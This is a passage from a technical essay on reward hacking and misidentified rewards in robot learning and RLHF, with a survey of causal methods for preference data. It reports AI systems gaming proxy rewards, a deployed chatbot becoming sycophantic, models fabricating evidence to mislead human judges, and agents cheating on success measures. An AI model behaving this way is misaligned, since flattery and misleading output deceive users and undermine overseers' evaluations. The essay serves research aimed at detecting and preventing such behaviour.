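The experiments support the distinction. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that don't affect the true reward, performance on Reacher improved drastically, and the more of these inputs they left in, the worse it was. Performance on Feeding didn't improve, because its misleading input does affect the true reward and so wasn't removed. More data helped Feeding much more than Reacher. Going from 780 comparisons to 7,140 and then 52,326 raised the success rate on Feeding from 0.057 to 0.437 and then 0.603, but on Reacher only from 0.040 to 0.053 and then 0.100.

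Tien and colleagues define reward misidentification in a way that covers both faults, and they note that its sources vary widely. "Causal confusion" is too narrow a name for all these results. It could mislead someone looking for a repair, because a list of the true causes would help with the arm, but repairing the spoon task requires recordings from behind the head. Even the arm's failure came partly from extrapolation, since a small, incorrect weight did serious harm only at speeds outside the data.

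### Noisy labels and missing causes

Real annotators make mistakes, so Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge. One chose between runs with Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better run. It mislabelled fewer than 3 percent of the pairs. The reward learned from its labels was at least as accurate on test pairs as one learned from perfect labels, but the policy trained on that reward did far worse.

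Comparing reward functions directly shows how a learned reward can pass its tests and fail when optimised. EPIC measures the distance between two rewards, and the result depends on the states used for the comparison. On the states used for reward learning, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states that the policies reached during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). A larger reward network was also closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recordings, but further from it under optimisation.

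Leaving out a cause did the most damage. In a separate Feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the state of the food from the reward model, and success fell from 97.3 percent with full information to 4.0 percent. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. The robot didn't need to observe the food to feed the patient, since a policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99 percent of the time. But the reward model could not measure feeding without that information, and it put too much weight on the distance to the mouth and on irrelevant joint movements.

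A learned reward can also fail when its inputs include every cause. Scratching counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network had all the necessary measurements but failed to combine them, even with more data and a larger model. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

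### Overoptimisation in language models

Rewards learned for language models fail in a similar pattern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

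Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gold score, set to zero at the start, closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with different values of α and β for the two methods. In both formulas, α gives the initial benefit and β the rate at which it erodes. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β and has lost its whole gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and loses its gain at e times the distance, or about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

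Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy did not overoptimise more, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, both from the GPT-3 family. These coefficients are now dated, and the experiment did not cover every way a reward can fail. Its labels are right by construction because the gold model defines the goal. Gao and colleagues point out that any gap between what human labellers choose and what people really want would add to the decline they measured.

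### Length and formatting

Gao and colleagues used answer length to illustrate two faults. In extremal Goodhart, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, but the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. In causal Goodhart, informativeness might make answers both longer and better, so padding an answer would not improve it at any length. They expected extremal failure to explain most of the decline in the gold score, but their curves are not enough to distinguish the two.

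An experiment on the text can show whether length causes quality. If padding answers of ordinary length without adding information doesn't improve their quality, length isn't a cause of it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) runs a test of this kind to find out whether verbosity alone can make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. It uses mathematics questions because a correct answer can be very short or hundreds of words long.

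Researchers still disagree about whether length helps make an answer better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats verbosity, like flattery and formatting, as a surface trait that earns high scores without helping to cause success at the task. *One Bias After Another* cites earlier work showing that spurious correlation alone doesn't explain length bias well, because longer answers can also contain more information. The second view seems more accurate for ordinary answers. An answer can be longer because it adds something useful or because it is padded, and a reward model that counts words rewards both.

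*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the preferences of reward models with those of people, using pairs of answers that differ in one chosen feature. The models' preference rates differed from human rates by more than 50 percent for vagueness and jargon, substantially for length and agreement with the user, and by only about 15 percent for structure, such as lists. The models had thus learned the wrong preferences for vagueness and jargon. People also favour structured answers, so if the models choose them too often, much of the error comes from the human labels.

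Developers have mostly dealt with such features one at a time. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes this practice and lists bold text, links and emojis among the features that raters and reward models favour. It also reports that length accounts for much of the measured gain from training on preferences. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds another test, using pairs in which people preferred one answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will get these pairs wrong.

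Removing one bias can introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on a learned reward, from which they subtracted up to eight points for every hundred tokens in an answer. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the length penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. They suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes up words.

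The standard training objective helps to explain the side effect. Its exact solution reweights the starting model's answers:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Suppose length and confidence are jointly normal among the starting model's answers, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. If a developer lowers the weight on length by w, average confidence after training changes by

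$$-\frac{w}{\tau}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence}).$$

If shorter answers tend to be more confident, the covariance is negative and confidence rises, even though nobody changed the reward for confidence. The size of the effect depends on the starting model's answers, and a fixed set of test comparisons may not resemble them.

Lamparth and colleagues use this dependence to prove that scores on test data cannot show whether a correction will succeed. They construct four starting policies and keep the reward model, the correction and the test data the same. With one policy, the correction succeeds without side effects. With the other three, it improves the answers but shifts a different bias, shifts that bias without improving the answers, or makes the answers worse. Every score on the test data is identical in the four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of each test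 answer. To distinguish them, the tester has to examine answers from the optimised policies and measure the other features as well. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to do this.

### Agreement and approval

Optimising a reward for agreeing with the user reweights answers in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Suppose a starting model does this in 30 percent of its answers, and the reward model scores every endorsement τ points above every correction. Optimisation multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e, which raises the rate to 54 percent. A gap of 2τ raises it to 76 percent. The rate rises by fewer percentage points if the starting model seldom endorses false beliefs; with the 2τ gap, it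 goes from 1 percent to about 7 percent.

Scores usually vary within each group, so the general result allows for this variation. Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when endorsement has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\tau}$ among the starting model's answers. Under weak optimisation, this means that sycophancy rises if endorsements score higher on average. Under strong optimisation, a few endorsements with extremely high scores can matter more than the average, so a reward that scores corrections higher on average can still increase sycophancy. A similar condition holds for best-of-n sampling. In their experiments, the gap in reward predicted which way behaviour would drift.

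The gap has to come from the learned reward, and Shapira and colleagues trace it to labellers who favour agreement. If they are right, the reward model may have fitted the labels correctly. Agreement then earns approval without making the answer any better.

OpenAI encountered this problem in a deployed system in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

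The update's results in OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The user trial was an intervention, since it put the new policy in front of real users. It still did not reveal the sycophancy because it measured success by approval, the same kind of signal that the update had begun to reward.

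The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI also called its diagnosis an early assessment. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a broader cause, which was too much attention to short-term feedback.

### Persuading people without being right

More worryingly, optimisation may make wrong answers harder to recognise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with questions about long stories and with programming problems. For the stories, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to judge the answer with the passage in front of them. For the programs, they had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

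Reinforcement learning raised people's approval rate for the model's outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setting, but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points for programming and, for the stories, by 24.1 points when the reward model had learned from judgements on that task. The models had learned to fabricate supporting evidence and to write less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

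It is unclear whether ordinary training would produce this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model never received the stories. It scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers. The policy received a story cut to a few hundred tokens, which left out the information needed for the correct answer in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers against the story.

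Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story settings with complete stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they shortened the stories again, the newer model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study, the other story setting or the programming experiment, in which roughly a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

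The story plays the same role here as the food in Tien and colleagues' robot task. It determines whether an answer is correct, and a reward model without access to it has to score answers by how plausible the argument sounds. Wen and colleagues' human results still show that a policy optimised for plausibility can mislead people in a hurry, but they are weak evidence that standard training has this effect when the reward model has access to the facts. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they cite production systems trained on user feedback as real examples.

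Cheating rates that Gray Swan published in December 2026 show that agents still game their measures of success. Such rates don't show whether the cause was a misread label, a flawed label or a gap in the training data.

### Keeping the policy near the data

If a reward is reliable only near its data, one remedy is to keep the policy close to that data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes this idea precise using a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. It defines a correlated proxy as a reward that is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

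One example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow. Under normal driving, journeys tend to be shorter when average speed is higher. But a policy that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let $\Delta R$ be the policy's gain over the base policy in true reward and $\Delta \tilde R$ its gain in proxy reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

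$$\Delta R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta \tilde R - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of visited states and actions. It grows very quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy seldom did.

The earlier tutor example illustrates the bound. In the school's records, knowledge had a standard deviation of 10 and drilling of 1, and the score correlated with knowledge at 0.995. Suppose the tutor raises every pupil's score by one point. If the gain comes from teaching, knowledge shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, χ² is about 0.01, and the bound guarantees that knowledge rises by at least 0.9 points. If it comes from drilling, drilling shifts by a whole standard deviation, χ² is about 1.7, and the bound guarantees only that knowledge falls by no more than about 0.3 points. The true gain in that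 case is zero. The proxy rises equally under both methods, but the penalty is larger for drilling because the amount of drilling had varied much less in the past than pupils' knowledge.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward, where χ² measures the difference between the states and actions that the two policies visit. Standard RLHF instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalise differences between the policies' choices in each state. In a long task, small differences in each choice can add up to very different outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, giving slightly less insulin each time took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing choices is equivalent to comparing the states and actions visited, so the two methods differ only in the type of divergence.

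| Median true reward | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

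The χ² penalty beat the base policy in every task, and in the glucose task it did almost as well as training on the true reward. In pandemic control, it missed most of the possible improvement. These results use the penalty strength for each method that scored best on the true reward, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The strength suggested by the theory depends on r, and estimating r requires some measurements of the goal.

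Gao and colleagues had found less benefit in their setting. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It limited the decline in the gold score but didn't raise the score achievable at a given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

Tien and colleagues had less success with a KL divergence penalty. They trained a network to distinguish recorded states and actions from those of an optimised policy, froze it, and used its output to estimate the divergence. The penalty didn't help at any strength they tried, and the policy's performance got worse. Their explanation is that the penalty gave the policy something else to exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues also use a network to estimate divergence, but they keep retraining it as the policy changes, so errors that the policy exploits can be corrected. The reference data may also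 matter, because Tien and colleagues' recordings include completely random runs, which a policy can resemble while performing badly. Running both penalties on the same robot tasks would show which difference matters more.

Even a well-estimated penalty does little about a fault that is already common in the base policy. In the sycophancy example, going from 30 to 54 percent endorsement requires a KL divergence of only about 0.12, less than the 0.19 produced by drawing two answers and keeping the better one.

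## What passively collected preferences can and cannot reveal

Keeping a policy near its data helps only if the data determine what the annotators were responding to. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions, all standard in causal inference, under which a fixed set of comparisons determines this. Ordinary preference datasets often violate them.

### Consistency, unconfoundedness and positivity

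Write t for a prompt with two candidate responses, and L(t) for the label an annotator would give on seeing t, with 1 meaning that the annotator prefers the first response. Every annotator has such a potential label for every possible t, but the dataset holds labels only for the texts that each annotator happened to see. The developer wants the average of L(t) over annotators, which is the same as P(L = 1 | do(t)). Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's Proposition 1 states that under the three conditions this equals an average that the dataset does contain:

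$$\mathbb{E}[L(t)] = \mathbb{E}[L(t) \mid T = t] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid T = t].$$

The first equality requires unconfoundedness, which means that the labels people would give are independent of which texts they saw. The second requires consistency, which means that the recorded label for t is L(t). Positivity, or overlap, means that every t has some chance of appearing. Without it, the average on the right is undefined for some texts.

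Consistency fails when the records leave out something about the comparison that affects the user's choice. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) fits reward models to clicks on the queries that a conversational system suggests, and notes that users tend to click whichever suggestion comes first. If the records omit the order, they don't distinguish A listed above B from B listed above A, even though users choose differently in the two cases. Shuffling the order would average this out. But if the system always lists its top-scoring suggestion first, position and apparent quality rise together, and no analysis of the clicks can separate their effects.

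Unconfoundedness fails when something about the annotators affects both the texts they see and the answers they like. For example, suppose half the annotators are experts, who write 90 percent of the hard prompts and 10 percent of the easy ones. Experts prefer a dense answer to a plain one 80 percent of the time, and beginners do so 30 percent of the time, regardless of the prompt's difficulty. In the records, the dense answer wins on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75 percent, of hard prompts but only 35 percent of easy ones. A reward model trained on these records will score dense answers higher on hard prompts because experts wrote most of them, even though a randomly chosen annotator would prefer the dense answer 55 percent of the time on either kind. A beginner who asks a hard question will then get a dense answer, though beginners usually prefer plain ones.

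Recording each annotator's expertise would let the developer correct for this, but only if some beginners wrote hard prompts.

### Overlap among features

No text dataset can literally satisfy positivity. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and only a tiny fraction of them have any chance of appearing in a given dataset. A reward model is useful only because it scores responses that nobody has labelled.

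Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that a text affects the label only through a smaller set of latent features, such as how truthful it is and how well it follows the instructions. These features are latent because the dataset records only the text, so the model has to infer them. Under this assumption, two texts with the same features get the same label on average, so the dataset doesn't need to include a particular text if it includes others with the same combination of features. For example, the model can learn how annotators would judge a newly worded answer that is truthful but ignores the instructions if they have judged other answers of that kind.

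The features also have to differ within pairs. Liu and colleagues show this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Fitting it to comparisons amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, so the data give no information about a feature's weight if that feature never differs within a pair. For example, a dataset could contain answers of every length but no evidence about whether people like long answers, if the two answers in each pair were always equally long.

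Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of weak overlap with UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers that a language model has rated for several qualities. They varied the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following in the training data from 0 to 0.9. As the correlation rose, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent on test data like the training data, but from 64.5 to 57.8 percent on test data with the correlation reversed. The gap between the two tests roughly doubled, from 4.8 to 9.8 points. The reversed test was harder even at zero correlation, perhaps because its pairs more often set one quality against the other, so the initial gap shouldn't be attributed to the training data.

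They call this a statistical difficulty and not a failure of identifiability, and a short calculation shows the difference. Measure both features as differences within a pair, scaled to a variance of 1, and let ρ be their correlation. To learn which quality annotators care about more, the model relies on pairs in which one feature differs more than the other, and the variance of that contrast is

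$$\mathrm{Var}(z_1 - z_2) = 2(1 - \rho).$$

The variance is 2 when ρ is 0 and 0.2 when ρ is 0.9, so a developer would need roughly ten times as many comparisons to learn the relative weights equally well, which is expensive but possible. When ρ is 1, the variance is zero and no amount of data can determine the relative weights. Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to how close ρ is to 1, since it fell by less than two points as ρ rose to 0.9.

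### When the prompt reveals the labeller's objective

A second case study uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons of answers, judged for helpfulness or harmlessness. The labeller's objective is the confounder because it correlates with the type of prompt and also determines which answer the labeller prefers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how strongly prompt type and objective were correlated in the training data, then tested reward models on mismatched cases, such as a labeller who wants a helpful answer to the type of prompt usually judged for harmlessness.

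One of the three models compared is adversarial. A second network is trained to predict the objective from the reward model's internal representation of the text, and the reward model is trained to make that prediction fail. When prompt type and objective were fully aligned in training, all three models scored below 55 percent on mismatched cases, where chance is 50 percent. The adversarial model began to outperform the other two once the training data included some mismatched cases.

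The theory predicts that order of events. Adversarial training discourages the model from treating the prompt as a sign of the objective, which helps it make good use of a few mismatched examples. Without any such examples, the model has no data on how these labellers judge these prompts. Even a developer who knows every labeller's objective must then collect the missing comparisons.

### Separating the causes from the correlates

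Many repairs leave the dataset alone and change the model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose one called CausalRM. An ordinary reward model computes its score from h, a long list of numbers that summarises the prompt and response. CausalRM splits h into a part $z^c$, meant for the causes of the preference, and a part $z^{nc}$, meant for everything else, and computes the score from $z^c$ alone. An adversary tries to predict preferences from $z^{nc}$, and the encoder learns to make it fail. The two parts together must still allow a decoder to reconstruct h, so the model can't simply discard information. Training $z^c$ means maximising

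$$I(z^c; r) - \lambda\, I(h; z^c),$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells about another, and r is the preference. The model gains by keeping information that predicts the preference and pays for everything it keeps.

CausalRM predicted preferences on data from new sources more accurately than a standard reward model, at 85.6 percent against 83.0 on mathematics and 62.3 against 59.7 on dialogue. Language models trained on its scores also did better. They answered 89.6 percent of unfamiliar mathematics problems correctly, against 83.1 percent for models trained on the standard model's scores.

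Yang and colleagues also tested a false cue. They first tuned the starting model to favour the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", then put the phrase in front of 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones in the training set. In the test set, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on familiar dialogue fell by 11.4 points for the standard model and by only 1.7 points for CausalRM.

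This result is encouraging, but the objective doesn't explain it. In the altered training set, a rule that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither has it, is right 80 percent of the time. No reward model in the experiment predicted ordinary dialogue preferences that well. The formula above therefore favors keeping the phrase in $z^c$, because its presence predicts the label and takes only one bit per answer to record. The adversary would also push the phrase into $z^c$, since it removes from $z^{nc}$ whatever predicts preferences. Something else must have protected CausalRM, perhaps what the language model had learned beforehand or the way the network trains, and it may not do so for another cue. The method works only if the causes of preference can be told apart from their correlates by how well they predict labels. The training data can't confirm this, because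 a reliable correlate predicts labels too.

High held-out accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy either. InfoRM, an earlier method that filters information without splitting it, nearly matched the standard reward model on the unfamiliar mathematics comparisons, with 82.5 percent accuracy. But the policy trained on it got only 49.9 percent of the problems right. Yang and colleagues found that the policy had often stopped giving its final answer in the required format, which plausibly explains the low score.

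Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove two results about when such a split is possible. One applies if the developer can name the spurious attribute and measure either it or a stand-in such as response length, labelled S here. The features to keep are the largest set that is independent of S. The data determine that set, up to a relabelling that loses no information, provided that any event involving the other features becomes more or less likely as S changes. Two values of S can be enough for this.

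The guarantee is attractive, but the developer has to supply the causal knowledge by choosing S. The definition can also exclude useful features. If longer answers tend to be more informative, then informativeness isn't independent of length, so the method treats it as a feature to discard.

The other result needs no named attribute but uses several raters with different biases. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the latent features. In an example from Ng and colleagues, one rater responds to features 1 to 4 and another to features 3 to 5, so they share features 3 and 4. Under further conditions on how much the features and weights vary, the data determine which features all the raters share. These are exactly the legitimate features only if every rater responds to all the legitimate ones and no spurious feature influences every rater. Comparing raters can show where they differ,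 but not whether a feature they share is legitimate. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor considered by every rater would be indistinguishable from a true cause.

An easier way to get the missing information is to ask people why they chose as they did. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang et al., 2026) uses raters' stated reasons along with their choices, and reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods under distribution shift. This approach relies on raters stating the reasons that actually led to their choices. The recorded choices and reasons are only weak evidence of that, because people can give plausible reasons for choices they made on other grounds.

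### Borrowing somebody else's coin toss

An instrumental variable can correct for a confounder that nobody recorded. It has to affect the cause under study, have no connection with the confounder, and influence the outcome only through that cause. Suppose a company's logs show that approval is 10 points higher for every 100 extra words in an answer, but enthusiastic users also ask the kind of question that draws long answers. Suppose too that the company once assigned users at random to two versions of its assistant. One averaged 300 words per answer and got 62 percent approval, and the other averaged 200 words and got 60 percent. The assignment had nothing to do with enthusiasm, so the effect of length is

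$$\frac{62 - 60}{300 - 200} = 0.02 \text{ points per word},$$

or 2 points per 100 words instead of 10.

The logs can show that the versions differed in length, but not that length was the only difference that mattered to users. If the longer version was also more accurate, and accuracy alone raised approval by 3 points, then the extra length lowered approval by a point. With several different instruments, the developer might notice a contradiction, but the instruments could also share a fault and give the same wrong answer.

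In *Aligning as Debiasing*, Xia and colleagues (2024) use instrumental variables to reduce a language model's own biases. The reward model serves as the instrument, and they train the language model on the difference in reward between the language model's initial and altered versions. This made the output less biased and safer in two text-generation tasks. The approach looks less promising for confounded preferences, because an instrument must be unrelated to the confounder, and a reward model fitted to confounded labels is probably related to it.

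### Clicks, copies and thumbs

Most of the feedback a deployed assistant collects comes from ordinary use, as when people copy an answer, click a suggestion or occasionally press a thumbs-up button. These signals are plentiful and easy to collect, and they come from the people the assistant is meant to serve. But the system's past decisions and the users' habits determine what enters the logs. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) gives the example of a router that sends harder questions to a larger model. In the router's logs, the larger model may appear to do worse only because it got the harder questions.

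The same problem arises when choosing which signal to trust. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares feedback signals from users of the Meta AI assistant by how well each predicts whether a new user is still active in the second week. When thumbs-up made up 10 percentage points more of a user's first-day feedback, the odds of staying were 5 percent higher, which is about the difference between a 40 percent chance and a 41 percent chance. The same increase in thumbs-down went with 7 percent lower odds. "Love" reactions had the strongest positive correlation with staying, which is partly why they became the training signal. Users also tended to give them to encouraging and positive responses. A correlation across users can't show that earning more "Love" reactions makes people stay, because someone who already likes the product may both give them and come back.

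The larger problem is that users leave no feedback on many answers they like. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that users often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. Suppose users like 600 out of 1,000 answers of each kind, and copy half the factual answers they like but only 5 percent of the conversational ones. The logs will then contain 300 copies of factual answers and 30 of conversational ones. A model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure will rate factual answers ten times as highly.

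Propensity weighting divides the number of copies by the probability that a user who liked the answer would copy it. This correctly gives 600 in both cases (300/0.5 and 30/0.05). The method requires knowing these probabilities, and it fails for any kind of answer that users never copy, because there are no copies to count.

Wang and colleagues estimate the probabilities from the logs themselves, with a method called ImplicitRM. It assumes that a copy occurs exactly when the user likes the answer and is also disposed to act, and it treats the two as independent for a given text:

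$$P(\text{copy} \mid \text{text}) = P(\text{like} \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{text}).$$

One network estimates the chance that a user likes an answer, and another estimates the chance that the user acts. ImplicitRM uses both estimates to calculate how likely the user is to have liked each uncopied answer, then retrains both networks on the result. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if these probabilities are correct.

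The proof does not show how to tell whether the assumed probabilities are correct. Suppose users copy 20 percent of a certain kind of answer. They might like 40 percent of these answers and copy half of the ones they like. The chance that a user liked an uncopied answer is then 0.4 × 0.5/0.8, or 25 percent, and the total share liked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, which is 40 percent again. Or they might like 80 percent and copy a quarter of those. The chance for an uncopied answer is then 75 percent, and the total is 80 percent again. Each calculation returns the share it assumed, and both guesses fit the logs perfectly because the logs record only the product of the two probabilities. More logs would allow a more precise estimate of the 20 percent but would not help the developer separate it into those probabilities. That requires something from outside the logs, such as limits on how the two probabilities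 can vary from text to text.

In experiments, ImplicitRM recovered preferences better than the other methods tested. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, it explained 79 percent of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55 percent for a model that counted silence as dislike. On HelpSteer, which rates helpfulness, the figures were 31 and 12 percent, and standard propensity weighting, which also treated silence as dislike, explained 6 percent. But Wang and colleagues simulated the users. They started from datasets with explicit labels, hid some of the positive ones according to a rule, and kept a test set with the true labels to check the method against. A company with real logs has no such test set unless it collects explicit ratings from a sample of users, including those who would otherwise stay silent.

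ImplicitRM also assumes that a copy always means approval. Wang and colleagues mention misclicks as an exception, and a user might also copy a bad answer to complain about it. *CausalRM* by Wang, Pan and colleagues, which is a different method from Yang and colleagues' CausalRM, lists annotation errors among the basic problems of learning from clicks, copies and upvotes. Correcting for these errors requires knowing roughly how often they happen, which again can't be learned from the clicks alone.

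It is more honest to report the range of values consistent with the logs than a single figure. Frauen and colleagues recommend doing this through partial identification, along with sensitivity analysis, which shows how the estimate depends on the assumption in doubt. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users rate an answer and 80 of them approve. With no assumption about the other 900, the true approval rate could be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent. If the developer assumes that the silent users' odds of approving are between half and twice those of the raters, the range narrows to between 68 and 88 percent. Nothing in the logs supports the factor of two, but readers can see the assumption and dispute it.

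Better estimation helps once the data determine the answer. Frauen and colleagues favour double machine learning, which predicts both the treatment and the outcome from the context and estimates the effect from what those predictions leave unexplained. This makes the estimate less sensitive to errors in the predictions, but it doesn't correct for a confounder missing from the context.

### A perfect model of the rater

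Even when all three conditions hold, the comparisons can reveal only how the texts affect the label, not how well they serve the goal. If raters choose the more confident of two medical answers 70 percent of the time because they can't check either one, then confidence causes the label, and a correct causal analysis will include that effect. Removing it would make the model describe the raters less accurately, and someone would have reason to remove it only if they knew that confidence doesn't make an answer true.

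Frauen and colleagues make the same point about automated judges. If a judge favours long responses and there are no unbiased human labels to compare it with, its scores don't determine how much a change to the system helps users, and collecting more scores only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Adding raters doesn't help if they share a bias. For example, patients on a panel may disagree about tone and length but all trust responses that sound confident.

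Doctors could check a random sample of the medical answers to measure the goal and estimate how far the raters' labels depart from it. That estimate might not hold for a policy trained on the labels, which may write confident wrong answers far more often than its predecessor did. The doctors would have to check the new policy's answers as well.

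## Collecting data by intervention

Having doctors check a new policy's answers is already a small intervention, because it yields data on answers that the old policy would rarely have written. More generally, setting a variable by coin toss stops its usual causes from affecting it, so they no longer create a correlation between the variable and their other effects.

In the original recordings, the rule "brake if the light is on" predicted the driver better than a network that used the view of the road and was wrong in one frame in a hundred. More recordings of the same kind would not have changed that ranking. Suppose an engineer disconnects the light from the brake and sets it by coin toss in every frame while the same driver drives. The driver ignores the light, so the rule now matches the driver only half the time, while the network is still right 99 percent of the time. Ordinary supervised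 learning on these new frames would favour predicting from the road.

### Searching over sets of inputs

The engineer had to suspect the light, but De Haan and colleagues designed a repair for cloned policies that doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular input. If a clone has $n$ inputs, each one either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, so there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. MountainCar with the previous action added has three inputs and therefore eight possible sets, while Hopper has 14 inputs and 16,384 sets.

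Training a separate policy for every set would take too long, so they train one network that can act as any of them. Let G be a list of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each input that the policy may use. The network computes

$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G),$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so excluded inputs become zero. Including G itself lets the network distinguish an excluded input from one whose value happens to be zero. During training, G changes at random, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from whatever inputs remain.

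The recordings alone can't determine which G is right, but we can test a G by letting $\pi_G$ control the system for an episode and recording the total reward. A policy that relies on the previous action tends to do badly once it chooses that action itself. To avoid trying thousands of sets, de Haan and colleagues assume that each input adds some amount $w_i$ to the reward and estimate these amounts by linear regression on the episodes so far. At first they choose G uniformly, so $w_i$ is roughly the average reward with input i minus the average reward without it, as in an agricultural trial that varies several treatments at once. They then sample new sets with probability proportional to $e^{\langle w, G\rangle}$, where $\langle w, G\rangle$ is the sum of the weights of the included inputs. This favors inputs that have been associated with high rewards, and the final policy keeps the inputs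 with positive weights.

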